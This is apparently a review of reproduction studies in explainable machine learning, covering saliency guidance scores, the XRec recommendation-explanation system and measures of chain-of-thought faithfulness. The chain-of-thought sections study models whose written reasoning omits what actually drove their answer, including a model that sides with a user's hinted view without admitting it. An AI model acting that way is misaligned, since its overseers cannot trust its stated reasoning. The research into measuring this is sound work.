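Sauter and colleagues also examined the EPG score itself, which can be perfect even when a map highlights background inside the box. Rao and colleagues had therefore also measured how much of the saliency inside the box lay on the object. Sauter and colleagues proposed a stricter score, the share of all positive saliency that lies on the object. For a single picture, this is the product of the other two scores. On 100 COCO pictures, a guided B-cos network averaged 0.35 on EPG, 0.33 on the share of saliency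 inside the box that lay on the object, and 0.16 on the stricter score, so most of the positive saliency still lay off the object after guidance.

EPG also rises with box size (correlation 0.82). This is partly unavoidable, because a map spread evenly over the picture scores 0.8 if the box covers 80% of it and 0.05 if the box covers 5%. Comparisons between networks on the same pictures are still fair, but scores for large objects such as couches are hardly comparable with scores for small ones such as phones.

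To correct for box size, the team divided the EPG term in the loss by the square root of the box area in pixels. This version gave a higher F1 score and a lower EPG on VOC. The new loss may act mainly as weaker guidance, because it divides the EPG term by 100 for a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the team lists the same $\lambda$ for both losses.

Because a few annotations provide much of the benefit, it might be practical to outline objects exactly. Sauter and colleagues trained a network with outlines on 8% of the VOC images, and it did worse than one trained with boxes on 8%. They suspect that the small amount of context inside a box helps.

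They also asked 110 people whether six pictures showed real or toy cars, first with only the car visible and then with the whole scene. People changed their answer 99 times, and 80% of the changes were from wrong to right. Context can help identify an object, so saliency outside a box is not always a mistake. The team chose the pictures to make this point, so the survey doesn't measure how often context matters.

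### Why this reproduction succeeded

Rao and colleagues published most of their code. Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the repository, *model-guidance*, lists scripts for the data and pretrained weights, and example training commands. Sauter and colleagues found the documentation poor but could run most of the main experiments. They wrote to Rao and colleagues, who replied late and answered only some of their questions. The LICO teams, by contrast, had no training loop and received no written answer.

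The repository lacked the code for Waterbirds-100. Its description listed that code as coming "soon", but according to Ecosyste.ms, the code was last changed on 1 November 2023. Sauter and colleagues wrote that part from the paper, whose appendix gives the learning rate, the loss weight and the method for choosing the final network. Their results were close to the original ones, although they list 60 epochs for the guided networks and the original used 350.

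These facts suggest that published code helped but was not essential. The Waterbirds claim was reproduced without it. The IoU claim could not be reproduced because one threshold was missing from an otherwise largely complete repository. Most of the claims reproduced, probably because the paper and code together contained nearly every detail.

It probably also helped that most of the ten claims are comparisons, such as one loss beating another, which can hold even if every score shifts. Sauter and colleagues counted the claim about few annotations as reproduced because they found "same trends, different magnitudes". A claim about an exact gain would have failed with those results. Some of the claims were also likely to hold anyway. The Energy loss trains the network on the EPG score, so it would be surprising if another loss did better on it. LICO's losses, by contrast, did not include a saliency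 map.

The effects were also large. By the formula given earlier, a gain of 12.7 points with a standard deviation of 4 needs about two runs of each version, compared with eight for LICO's gain on ImageNet. Single runs are therefore less of a problem here, though Sauter and colleagues rightly call their results indicative. The original gain in F1 was small, and the claim about it was one of the two that held only in part. One case isn't enough to tell how much each of these conditions contributed.

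### Localisation and reasoning

A map that falls inside the box after training is evidence of localisation, but not enough to show that the network now reasons differently. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) shows one way a map can change while the prediction stays the same. Many classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the snow adds 2 to the score for "wolf" and 0 to the score for "husky". If training lowers both contributions by 2, to 0 and −2, the difference is still 2. The snow then affects the probabilities as much as before, but it has vanished from the wolf map. The networks that Rao and colleagues trained on VOC and COCO do not have this loophole, because each class has its own yes-or-no probability.

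Setpal and Liu also compared the Energy loss with their own method, over three runs. On Waterbirds pictures with the wrong background, the Energy loss raised accuracy from 41.7% to 51.3%, so three teams have now found a gain on this dataset. On ImageNet pictures with replaced backgrounds, it made no difference with maps of the usual resolution (74.8% with and without it) and added about one point with finer maps. On a dataset of dog breeds, it helped at two levels of difficulty but not at the hardest. They suspect that the softmax loophole explains the weak results on ImageNet, but they have not isolated its effect.

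Tests on altered inputs give more direct evidence of what a network relies on. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, placed pictures of clothes on unrelated backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually matched the label. They then broke the link between shortcut and label, and also showed the networks the object alone or the shortcut alone. Losses that act on the saliency map moved up to 14 points more saliency onto the object on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. The accuracy gain is optimistic because the team chose the loss weights on the same test. Training on pictures showing only the object, which changes what the network can learn from rather than how its map looks, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

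It also helps to compute the map with a method that training did not target. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained text classifiers so that the attention weights in the last layer would match words that people had marked as relevant. Agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. Measured with DecompX, which traces each word through the whole network, it rose only from 57.5 to 57.8. The network had changed its last layer and kept using other words in the layers below. Accuracy on new kinds of text still improved slightly, so finding that both the map and accuracy improved does not prove that one caused the other. When the team forced a map that spans all layers to match the marked words, agreement under DecompX rose to 81.3, but the classifiers became less accurate.

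## XRec: a language model trained to explain recommendations

*XRec* (Ma, Ren and Huang, 2024) connected a recommender system to a language model, which writes a short text about why someone would like a particular book or restaurant. The explanations in the earlier cases were maps or importance scores computed from the model itself. The paper reported that XRec's explanations were better and more consistent than those of four older systems. One reproduction found a smaller, less consistent advantage, and another found that the recommender's signal did not improve the explanations.

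### How XRec works

The recommender is LightGCN, a network that learns only from which users chose which items. It gives every user and item an embedding, here a list of 64 numbers, and repeatedly mixes each embedding with those of its neighbours. Users with similar histories therefore get similar numbers. The predicted interest of user $u$ in item $i$ is the inner product of their embeddings:

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = e_u^{T} e_i$$

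A small adapter turns the two embeddings into vectors that a language model can process. It consists of eight linear layers, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes. The language model is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and its weights stay frozen. The adapted vectors fill positions reserved for the user and the item in the model's prompt.

Ma and colleagues feared that two vectors would have little influence in a long prompt, so XRec also injects them into every layer. If $x_i$ is the content of a reserved position and $a_i$ the adapted vector, the position's query becomes

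$$q_i = W_q x_i + W_q a_i$$

and its key and value, the other two quantities that attention uses, change in the same way.

The prompt also contains the item's name and two profiles that GPT-3.5 wrote. The item profile describes the kind of person who would like the item, based on its description and reviews. The user profile summarises the user's tastes, based on items they chose before.

Training changes only the adapter, to make Llama predict a reference explanation word by word. GPT-3.5 wrote these references too, in at most 50 words each, using only the user's review of the item. The references therefore contain no information about why LightGCN scored the item as it did.

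Suppose LightGCN gives a taqueria a high score because the user went to three bars whose other customers also eat there. A faithful explanation would mention the bars. But if the user's review praises the tacos, the reference explanation will be about tacos, and a generated explanation about tacos will score well. That explanation is plausible, but LightGCN is not trained on menus or reviews. Its embeddings may correlate with a taste for tacos without representing that taste. The test cases are also actual purchases and visits, whether or not LightGCN would have recommended them.

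Some references do not match the review. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a customer praises the food and drinks but finds the service slow at first. GPT-3.5's version leaves out the service and adds a "cozy atmosphere" that the review doesn't mention. Their code page shows XRec explaining a recommendation of an Asian grocery to a user whose profile lists American comfort food, barbecue and Italian cooking. The explanation praises the shop's selection of Asian ingredients and could be given to any customer.

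### What the scores measure

All but one of the scores compare the generated text with the reference. For GPTScore, GPT-3.5 rates from 0 to 100 how well their meanings match. BARTScore is based on how probable another language model finds the reference given the generated text, and BLEURT comes from a model trained to rate similarity. BERTScore represents each token by a vector that depends on its context, and looks for the closest match in the other text. For a generated text $g$ and a reference $r$,

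$$P = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{a \in g}\max_{b \in r}\cos(a,b), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{b \in r}\max_{a \in g}\cos(a,b)$$

The F1 version is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$. Raw scores are high even for unrelated sentences, so the software can rescale them to put unrelated text near 0. The XRec scores of about 0.4 appear to be rescaled, and would correspond to raw scores of about 0.9.

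Word choice affects BERTScore even when the wording carries no information about the user. Many reference explanations for books begin "The user would buy the book because". A 40-word explanation that copies this opening gets a nearly perfect match on about a sixth of its tokens.

The remaining measure is the share of generated sentences that are unique. Ma and colleagues also report the standard deviation of each similarity score over the test examples, and they describe a low standard deviation as stability. By this measure, a system that wrote equally mediocre explanations for everyone would count as stable. Stability in this sense is different from robustness, since they don't alter the input.

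Ma and colleagues state that XRec consistently outperformed the older systems. In their table, XRec had the best average in 19 of 21 comparisons. PETER, a 2021 system that generates text from user and item identifiers, had the best average in the other two, which were BERTScore precision on Amazon books (0.428 against XRec's 0.419) and BARTScore on Google reviews.

### The reproduction

In *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"*, Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025) used the published code and the same three datasets (Amazon books, Yelp and Google reviews). They reused the published embeddings and profiles, so they retrained only the adapter. The code didn't include BARTScore, BLEURT or the ablations, so they wrote these themselves. Ma and colleagues quickly answered their questions about the two scores.

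The reproduction replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge with a Llama model. The table gives averages, with standard deviations over the test examples for the judge. The PETER and PEPLER figures come from the original paper, because Mishra and colleagues did not rerun the older systems. (PEPLER, from 2023, builds on the language model GPT-2.)

| | PETER | PEPLER | XRec, original | XRec, reproduced | Reproduced without profiles |
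|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1, Amazon | 0.404 | 0.354 | 0.412 | 0.398 | 0.391 |
| BERTScore F1, Yelp | 0.251 | 0.305 | 0.373 | 0.316 | 0.360 |
| BERTScore F1, Google | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.431 | 0.403 | 0.410 |
| BLEURT, Amazon | −0.294 | −0.295 | −0.106 | −0.124 | −0.205 |
| BLEURT, Yelp | −0.582 | −0.335 | −0.229 | −0.190 | −0.301 |
| BLEURT, Google | −0.338 | −0.289 | −0.244 | −0.330 | −0.313 |
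| Judge, Amazon | 77.7 ± 11.2 | 78.8 ± 11.4 | 82.6 ± 9.6 | 67.1 ± 20.5 | 64.9 ± 21.9 |
| Judge, Yelp | 67.0 ± 15.6 | 67.5 ± 14.2 | 74.5 ± 11.5 | 53.2 ± 19.2 | 51.6 ± 22.1 |
| Judge, Google | 65.2 ± 17.0 | 61.6 ± 17.2 | 69.1 ± 14.2 | 54.4 ± 24.0 | 49.2 ± 24.8 |

On BERTScore and BLEURT, the reproduced XRec beat every older system in 7 of 12 comparisons. PETER beat it on Amazon in precision and F1, and on Google reviews in recall. PEPLER beat it on Yelp in recall and on Google reviews in BLEURT. Some of these margins are small. PETER's lead in F1 on Amazon is 0.006, about two and a half times the standard error from 3,000 test examples, and its lead in recall on Google reviews could be due to chance. The word "consistently" is therefore not accurate for the reproduced results, but XRec still did better than PETER more often than not.

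Mishra and colleagues say their results have generally lower means and higher standard deviations in several metrics. For full XRec, the higher spread is mostly confined to the new judge's scores, and 11 of the 15 other standard deviations were lower than in the original. The description fits the version without profiles better, where 10 of 15 were higher. BARTScore rose sharply, from −3.80 to −3.06 on Amazon, while most other averages fell. That suggests a different implementation of the score and makes comparison with the published baselines meaningless.

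The paper's verdicts also differ between sections. The results section rejects the claims that XRec consistently beats the older systems and that profiles improve it, but the conclusion reports "limited support" for both. The paper supports the other two claims, that every explanation is unique and that injecting the embeddings helps.

### Removing the profiles

Profiles had a mixed effect in both studies. Ma and colleagues write that removing them significantly reduced stability. Yet on Amazon the standard deviation of GPTScore was 9.60 both with and without profiles, and on Google reviews it was slightly lower without them. The average GPTScore on Google reviews was also higher without profiles (69.7) than with them (69.1).

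In the reproduction, the judge preferred explanations written with profiles on all three datasets. But BERTScore F1 was lower with profiles on Google reviews and Yelp. The difference was less than the standard error on Google reviews and much larger, at 0.044, on Yelp. Mishra and colleagues discuss only the Google result.

The Yelp result may have more to do with training time than with profiles. To save computation, the team stopped some runs early when the training loss no longer improved. Full XRec trained on Yelp for 1 hour 51 minutes, which would cover only about a quarter of the training data at the speed of the full Amazon run. The version without profiles trained longer, for 2 hours 35 minutes. Early stopping may also help explain why BERTScore fell furthest below the original on Yelp.

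### Removing the recommender's signal

The embeddings are the only part of XRec's input that comes from the recommender. If explanations score as well without them, the score is not evidence that the explanations reflect the recommender's reasons. If the score drops without them, that is still limited evidence, because the embeddings might help the model guess what the user's review praises without revealing why the recommender chose the item.

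Mishra and colleagues repeated the original ablations and added two of their own on Amazon books. One removed the embeddings and the adapter entirely. The other kept the adapter but gave it the same random user and item embeddings for every example. An asterisk marks runs tested on 300 examples instead of 3,000.

| Version | Judge | BERTScore F1 | BLEURT | Unique sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
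| Full XRec | 67.1 ± 20.5 | 0.398 ± 0.079 | −0.124 | 1.000 |
| No profiles | 64.9 ± 21.9 | 0.391 ± 0.084 | −0.205 | 1.000 |
| No injection into the layers | 60.4 ± 27.9 | 0.268 ± 0.336 | −0.263 | 0.993 |
| No profiles, no injection* | 60.0 ± 24.6 | 0.378 ± 0.080 | −0.357 | 1.000 |
| No embeddings | 57.8 ± 27.7 | 0.271 ± 0.102 | −0.455 | 0.999 |
| Fixed random embeddings* | 57.3 ± 29.1 | 0.242 ± 0.308 | −0.313 | 1.000 |

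Every version without injection did worse than full XRec, which suggests that the signal matters, but most of the drop in BERTScore could come from a minority of broken outputs. Removing injection lowers BERTScore by 0.130 when the profiles are present but by only 0.013 when they are missing, and the larger drop comes with a fourfold increase in spread. The model without injection sometimes produced strings of digits in place of all or part of an explanation. A mix of 90% ordinary explanations averaging 0.38 and 10% unusable ones averaging −0.7 would give almost exactly the mean and spread in the table. The judge's scores fell by 5 to 7 points with or without profiles, so injection may still have some benefit.

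Removing the embeddings completely also removes everything the adapter learned about the expected format. Llama then tended to answer conversationally, and one answer began "Sure! Here's why a user might buy". XRec's explanations usually begin "The user would enjoy" or "The user would buy". A lower score could therefore result from losing the format as easily as from losing the embeddings' signal.

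Fixed random embeddings are a better control, similar to the random cues in visual question answering, because the adapter can still learn the format. The judge scored this version about 10 points below full XRec. However, it too produced strings of digits, and it trained for only two hours, compared with almost ten for full XRec, with early stopping and on a less powerful graphics processor.

However, Mishra and colleagues report that the training loss ended at a similar level with fixed embeddings as with real ones. They suggest that the loss may not be very informative here, but it measures how well the model predicts the reference text, which is all the adapter is trained to improve. If the loss is no lower with real embeddings, they added little information about the reference text, and the gap in scores may be mostly due to a fault in generation.

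Brița, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in an independent reproduction, *Revisiting XRec*. They confirmed most of the original claims but could not fully replicate the gain from injecting embeddings into every layer. They found that the graph network did not improve the explanations, and they attribute the gain to the adapter acting as a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors that steers a frozen language model much as a written instruction would. The two teams disagree about injection, though the broken outputs in Mishra and colleagues' run could explain much of the disagreement.

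In the original paper, Ma and colleagues found that XRec did about as well on users who did not appear in the training data as on those who did. They interpret this as evidence that XRec generalises to new users. But one would also expect this result if the user's embedding hardly mattered, because LightGCN has no history from which to learn a useful embedding for a new user. This evidence is tentative because Brița and colleagues could not fully replicate the reported effects of sparse data.

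The perfect uniqueness score doesn't show that the recommender's signal personalises the text either, because the version that gave everyone the same embeddings also scored 1.000. Even a random string of digits counts as unique, and book titles and profiles are enough to make sentences differ.

Mishra and colleagues think XRec's biggest limitation is that it is independent of the recommender it is supposed to explain. They expect this problem to be worst for unusual recommendations, when users most need an explanation. *FIRE* (2025) makes the broader criticism that systems trained on reviews often offer generic praise or irrelevant details instead of the model's reasons.

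### Judges and other sources of variation

The new judge is probably the main reason the judged scores fell by 15 to 21 points. Mishra and colleagues document the replacement and acknowledge that it makes the original claims hard to assess, but they identify the model as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in the main text and as Llama 2 with 7 billion in an appendix. They could have separated the effect of the judge from that of retraining by running the new judge on the explanations that Ma and colleagues had published with their code, but they report no such test.

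*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of film recommendation explanations from 14 language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with ratings from 216 people. The models ranked the explanations in a moderately similar order to people, but their ratings agreed poorly with people's and depended on model size. Neither people nor models reliably noticed false content. The raters had no reference text, so the task differed from XRec's, but the result is a good reason not to compare a score of 82.6 from one judge with 67.1 from another.

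The original paper does not give the number of epochs or the batch size. Mishra and colleagues trained for one epoch with a batch size of one, because larger batches gave poor results for reasons they did not find. They also list which runs stopped early and which used only 300 test examples. With a standard deviation of 22, an average over 300 examples has a standard error of about 1.3 points. They do not report the sampling settings for text generation or any repeated training runs, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

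One automatic judge can rank a system first while another ranks it last on the same texts. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, retrained XRec and five older systems on five other Amazon categories. They split each review into single statements, such as "the material feels cheap", and measured what share of each system's statements the review-based reference supported. When Llama 3.1 8B judged each statement against the whole reference, XRec had the highest share in four categories, with a maximum of 32.9%. When a smaller model trained to recognise logical entailment compared statements in pairs, XRec had the lowest share in the same four.

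Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disagreement to the different units of comparison. Model family may also contribute, since Wardatzky and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour text from their own family, and XRec generates its explanations with Llama 2. All six systems had a BERTScore F1 between 0.81 and 0.90, apparently without rescaling, although on average at least two thirds of their statements lacked support in the reference.

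## Written reasoning in language models: a measure of faithfulness retested

XRec used a language model to explain a separate recommender, but language models can also explain their own answers. When a user asks for step-by-step work, they write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, usually improves the answer and reads like an account of how the model reached it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that it explains the answer only if it is faithful, and they devised tests of whether it is. A replication on other models reproduced part of their main pattern, but also found that the measure behind it was closely tied to accuracy.

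### Tampering with the reasoning

The model reads its own reasoning before it answers, so the text can influence the answer, whereas a post-hoc saliency map cannot. But the model may already favour an answer after reading the question, in which case the text only justifies it. One question in the original experiments says that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. If the written steps matter, altering them should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues altered them in four ways:

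- Early answering cuts the reasoning off after a given sentence and asks for the answer.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into one sentence and lets the model continue from there. When the 24% became 20%, the model arrived at 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.
- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning. If accuracy fell, the exact wording might carry hidden information.
- Filler tokens replace the reasoning with rows of dots. If these helped too, the benefit might come from extra computation and not from the content.

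The main experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Dots did not raise accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected it. Lanham and colleagues stress that each test can rule out only one way the reasoning might be unfaithful, because nobody has an independent record of how the model reached its answer.

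To compare models of different sizes, they used a cheaper measure. They asked each of $n$ questions with and without reasoning and counted how often the answer stayed the same:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer without reasoning} = \text{answer with reasoning}\big]$$

Reasoning with a high $U$ counts as unfaithful, since the model apparently did not need it. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six, it did so more often than models of any other size. On addition problems, $U$ rose with model size and was higher for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that only models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task. Current models are far more capable than these, so the 13 billion figure is now mainly of historical interest.

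### The replication

Because the original models were not public, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović tested whether the pattern holds for other models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). They used the same eight benchmarks, similar addition problems and three families of open models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion).

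Measured faithfulness also declined among larger Llama 2 models, though not on every benchmark. The largest model repeated its answer more often than the smallest on five of the eight benchmarks, and on six when the team reshuffled the answer choices. The decline began below 13 billion parameters. On the addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest $U$ for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. The best size therefore did not depend on difficulty, but three sizes are too few to settle that.

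Bentham and colleagues also report a V-shape for Pythia DPO, with its lowest point at 1 billion parameters. The left side of the V is clear, as $U$ averaged over the benchmarks falls from 98% for the smallest model to 24% at 1 billion. The right side is doubtful, because the average then rises to 30% at 2.8 billion with the original order of choices but falls from 36% to 29% with the reshuffled order. These models also hardly beat guessing at any size, so we cannot infer from them what happens as a model masters a task.

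FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend, but its results may contain an error. On ARC-Easy, one of the sets of science questions, the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters have identical scores to two decimals. Their accuracy is near chance, while a model with 248 million parameters gets about half the questions right. The smallest model may have been run in place of the 2.85-billion and 11.3-billion models.

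### Always answering "A"

The smallest Pythia model repeated its answer almost every time because it favoured particular letters. On TruthfulQA, where the correct choice is always "A" in the original order, it scored 100% without reasoning. Its score fell to 26% when the team shuffled the choices.

Bentham and colleagues corrected for this habit by asking each question twice without reasoning, reordering the choices the second time, and measuring how often the model picked the same letter. They divided $U$ by this rate, $N$. They also gave the choices in one order without reasoning and in a different order with reasoning, and counted how often the model chose the same answer, whatever its letter. The table gives percentages for ARC-Easy.

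| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Same answer, same order | Same answer, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 75.4 | 75.9 | 67.3 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 83.5 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 92.4 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Pythia DPO, 70 million | 22.8 | 100.0 | 25.0 |
| Pythia DPO, 1 billion | 23.2 | 39.6 | 23.0 |
| Pythia DPO, 2.8 billion | 24.4 | 34.2 | 24.2 |

Changing the order removes the small models' high scores, and the resulting scores closely resemble accuracy. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy with reasoning explained 2.5% of the variation in the original measure ($R^2 = 0.025$), 74% after division by $N$, and 86% with different orders.

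### Why accuracy gets into the measure

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four choices each, such as "What is the largest organ in the human body?" with the choices brain, liver, stomach and skin. A strong model can answer 80 of them outright and guesses the rest. If reasoning doesn't spoil the answers it already had, those 80 stay the same. On the other 20, its guess matches whatever the reasoning leads to about one time in four, which adds 5. The answers therefore agree on 85 questions. Accuracy without reasoning is also 85%, because a quarter of the guesses are right. A weaker model that can answer 40 outright gets 40 + 15 = 55 on both counts. If $k$ is the share of questions that a model can answer outright and $m$ is the number of choices,

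$$U = k + \frac{1-k}{m} = \text{accuracy without reasoning}$$

The strong model scores as less faithful, although the example does not specify how either model uses its reasoning. When the strong model writes out its reasoning, it may reach "skin" by ruling out the other organs one by one. The answer still counts against it because the model would also have chosen "skin" without that reasoning.

The original results show the same connection. On ARC-Easy, the 175-billion-parameter model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two answers had to agree on at least 92% of the questions. The eight benchmarks fall in almost the same order whether ranked by how little early answering changed the answer or by accuracy without reasoning, with only TruthfulQA out of place. Lanham and colleagues compared their scores with the accuracy gained through reasoning and found little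 correlation. They suggested that a model may rely more on its reasoning when it cannot do the task without it. That may be true, but $U$ cannot distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that uses it and would have been right anyway.

The correction also creates some of the link with accuracy. For example, suppose three models ignore their reasoning completely and choose "A" whenever they cannot answer, but can answer none, half and all of the questions. $U$ is 100% for each, as it should be, because all three are equally unfaithful. After a shuffle, however, they repeat the letter on 100%, 62.5% and 25% of questions, so their corrected scores are 1, 1.6 and 4. The $R^2$ of 0.74 may therefore come partly from the correction. But the Llama 2 scores follow accuracy closely even without it, and Bentham and colleagues' advice not to use the measure for faithfulness still holds.

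### The consequence for training

If further training raises the number of questions the weaker model answers outright from 40 to 80, $U$ rises from 55% to 85%. The model then appears less faithful, even if it uses its reasoning exactly as before. Training that made it forget facts would make it appear more faithful. Like Insertion and Deletion, the measure can mislead when used to compare two different models, including one model before and after training.

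Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models on Lanham and colleagues' four tests, one at a time. They measured how much the probability of the original answer dropped after a change to the reasoning, except on the paraphrasing test, where the probability should stay the same. Training on one test improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on the added-mistakes test worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 comparisons, so the tests do not all measure one property.

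Accuracy on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, rose in every configuration, by an average of 6.3 or 7.8 points depending on the type of training. The faithfulness scores may therefore have risen only because the model became better at finishing the argument. If training raises the probability of an answer from 0.70 to 0.80 with full reasoning and leaves it at 0.60 with shortened reasoning, the score doubles from 0.10 to 0.20.

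Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found that a more refined measure based on hiding the reasoning can rank models in the wrong order. They gave two models misleading hints and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, yet hiding the reasoning shifted Qwen's answers less.

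Human judgements connect faithfulness with accuracy in the opposite direction. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and found that 69% of the unfaithful cases had wrong answers. Flagging every wrong answer detected unfaithful reasoning at least as well as any purpose-built metric it tested. People may find it easier to spot flaws in reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that human ratings can measure only plausibility also applies here.

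### Training on words that matter

A useful control is to train a second copy of the model on correct answers alone. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used this control on two versions of the language model Tulu-2 in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. Their method blanks out each word in turn to find the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's prediction. In "I hate waking up early", that might be "hate". They then trained the model to name this word, blank it out, or replace it so that the prediction would flip. An explanation passes the test if the corresponding edit changes the prediction.

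Faithfulness improved in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on a set of tweets, the share of named words that passed the test rose from 14.0% to 25.5%, and the share of successful replacements rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. The copies trained on correct answers scored 14.1% and 27.0%. This control improved 6 of the 18 scores, none by more than 4 points, so learning the task better does not explain the gains. However, the training examples and the test both rely on editing influential words, and three quarters of the words that the trained model named for the tweets still failed.

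### Training models to admit what influenced them

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) check a model's reasoning against its behaviour on a second version of the question. They add a cue to a two-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second language model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. Training then favours reasoning that leads to correct predictions and discourages reasoning that leads to wrong ones.

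The main score is the square root of the product of two rates, how often the simulator detects a cue that changed the answer and how often it correctly finds no influence. Blaming the cue every time therefore does little to raise a model's score. On SNLI, a set of logical-entailment problems, detection rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. With false alarms at 3%, the score would rise from $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.97} = 0.34$ to $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.97} = 0.92$.

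Over five seeds, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. In one example, the user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggests that it was not. Before training, the model answered "No" without mentioning the user's view as a reason. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, said it would adjust its answer to the user's opinion, and again answered "No".

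The benefit was much smaller outside this setting. When another model wrote varied follow-up questions instead of adding cues, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers, not from the reasoning. Training with cues in favour of an answer raised the score from 34% to 72%, but training with cues against an answer raised it only from 53% to 57%. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, so higher accuracy could not be mistaken for greater faithfulness.

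Hase and Potts released their code, including a small version of the experiment that costs about $6 to run, but no one appears to have independently retested their method or Doi and colleagues' method yet.

### Do explanations help predict behaviour?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer evidence in favour of self-explanations from models without such special training. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first model's judgement of a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the only difference between the patients is age and the judgement flips, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

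$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

"Acc" is the accuracy of the predictions about the model, not of the model's own answers. If explanations raise it from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

The experiment covered 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and five predictor models. Explanations helped for all 18, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. They helped most on diabetes diagnoses (42.8%) and least on moral dilemmas (6.0%). The conclusion was the same when the test was repeated with chains of thought instead of explanations written for the user.

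Any sensible explanation might provide some of this benefit. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Like random cues in visual question answering, this keeps the form of the guidance but removes its special source. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The drop was consistent across all five families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. However, another model's explanation still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

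For between 5% and 15% of explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the genders were swapped, it swerved. Larger models scored better in the Qwen 3 family, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. The decline in faithfulness with size that Lanham and colleagues reported therefore does not appear on this measure.

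## What the wider record of replication shows

Independent teams have retested many more explanation methods than the ones described so far. Their reports cannot be combined into a failure rate for the field, because of how people choose, carry out and publish reproductions.

### Who reproduces explanation research

Students write many of these reports. A main outlet is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual call for reports that retest papers from leading conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR. Papers with Code ran the 2020–2021 round, and the journal *ReScience* published the accepted reports. Many later reproductions, including both studies of DDS, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which gives some of them a reproducibility certification.

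One university course supplied 9 of the 23 reports, across all areas of machine learning, that the challenge accepted in its 2020–2021 round. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes the course, which is compulsory for master's students in AI at the University of Amsterdam. About 150 students a year spend a month rebuilding recent methods in groups. In 2020–2021, 30 of the 32 groups submitted a report to the challenge, encouraged by a 5% boost to their grade.

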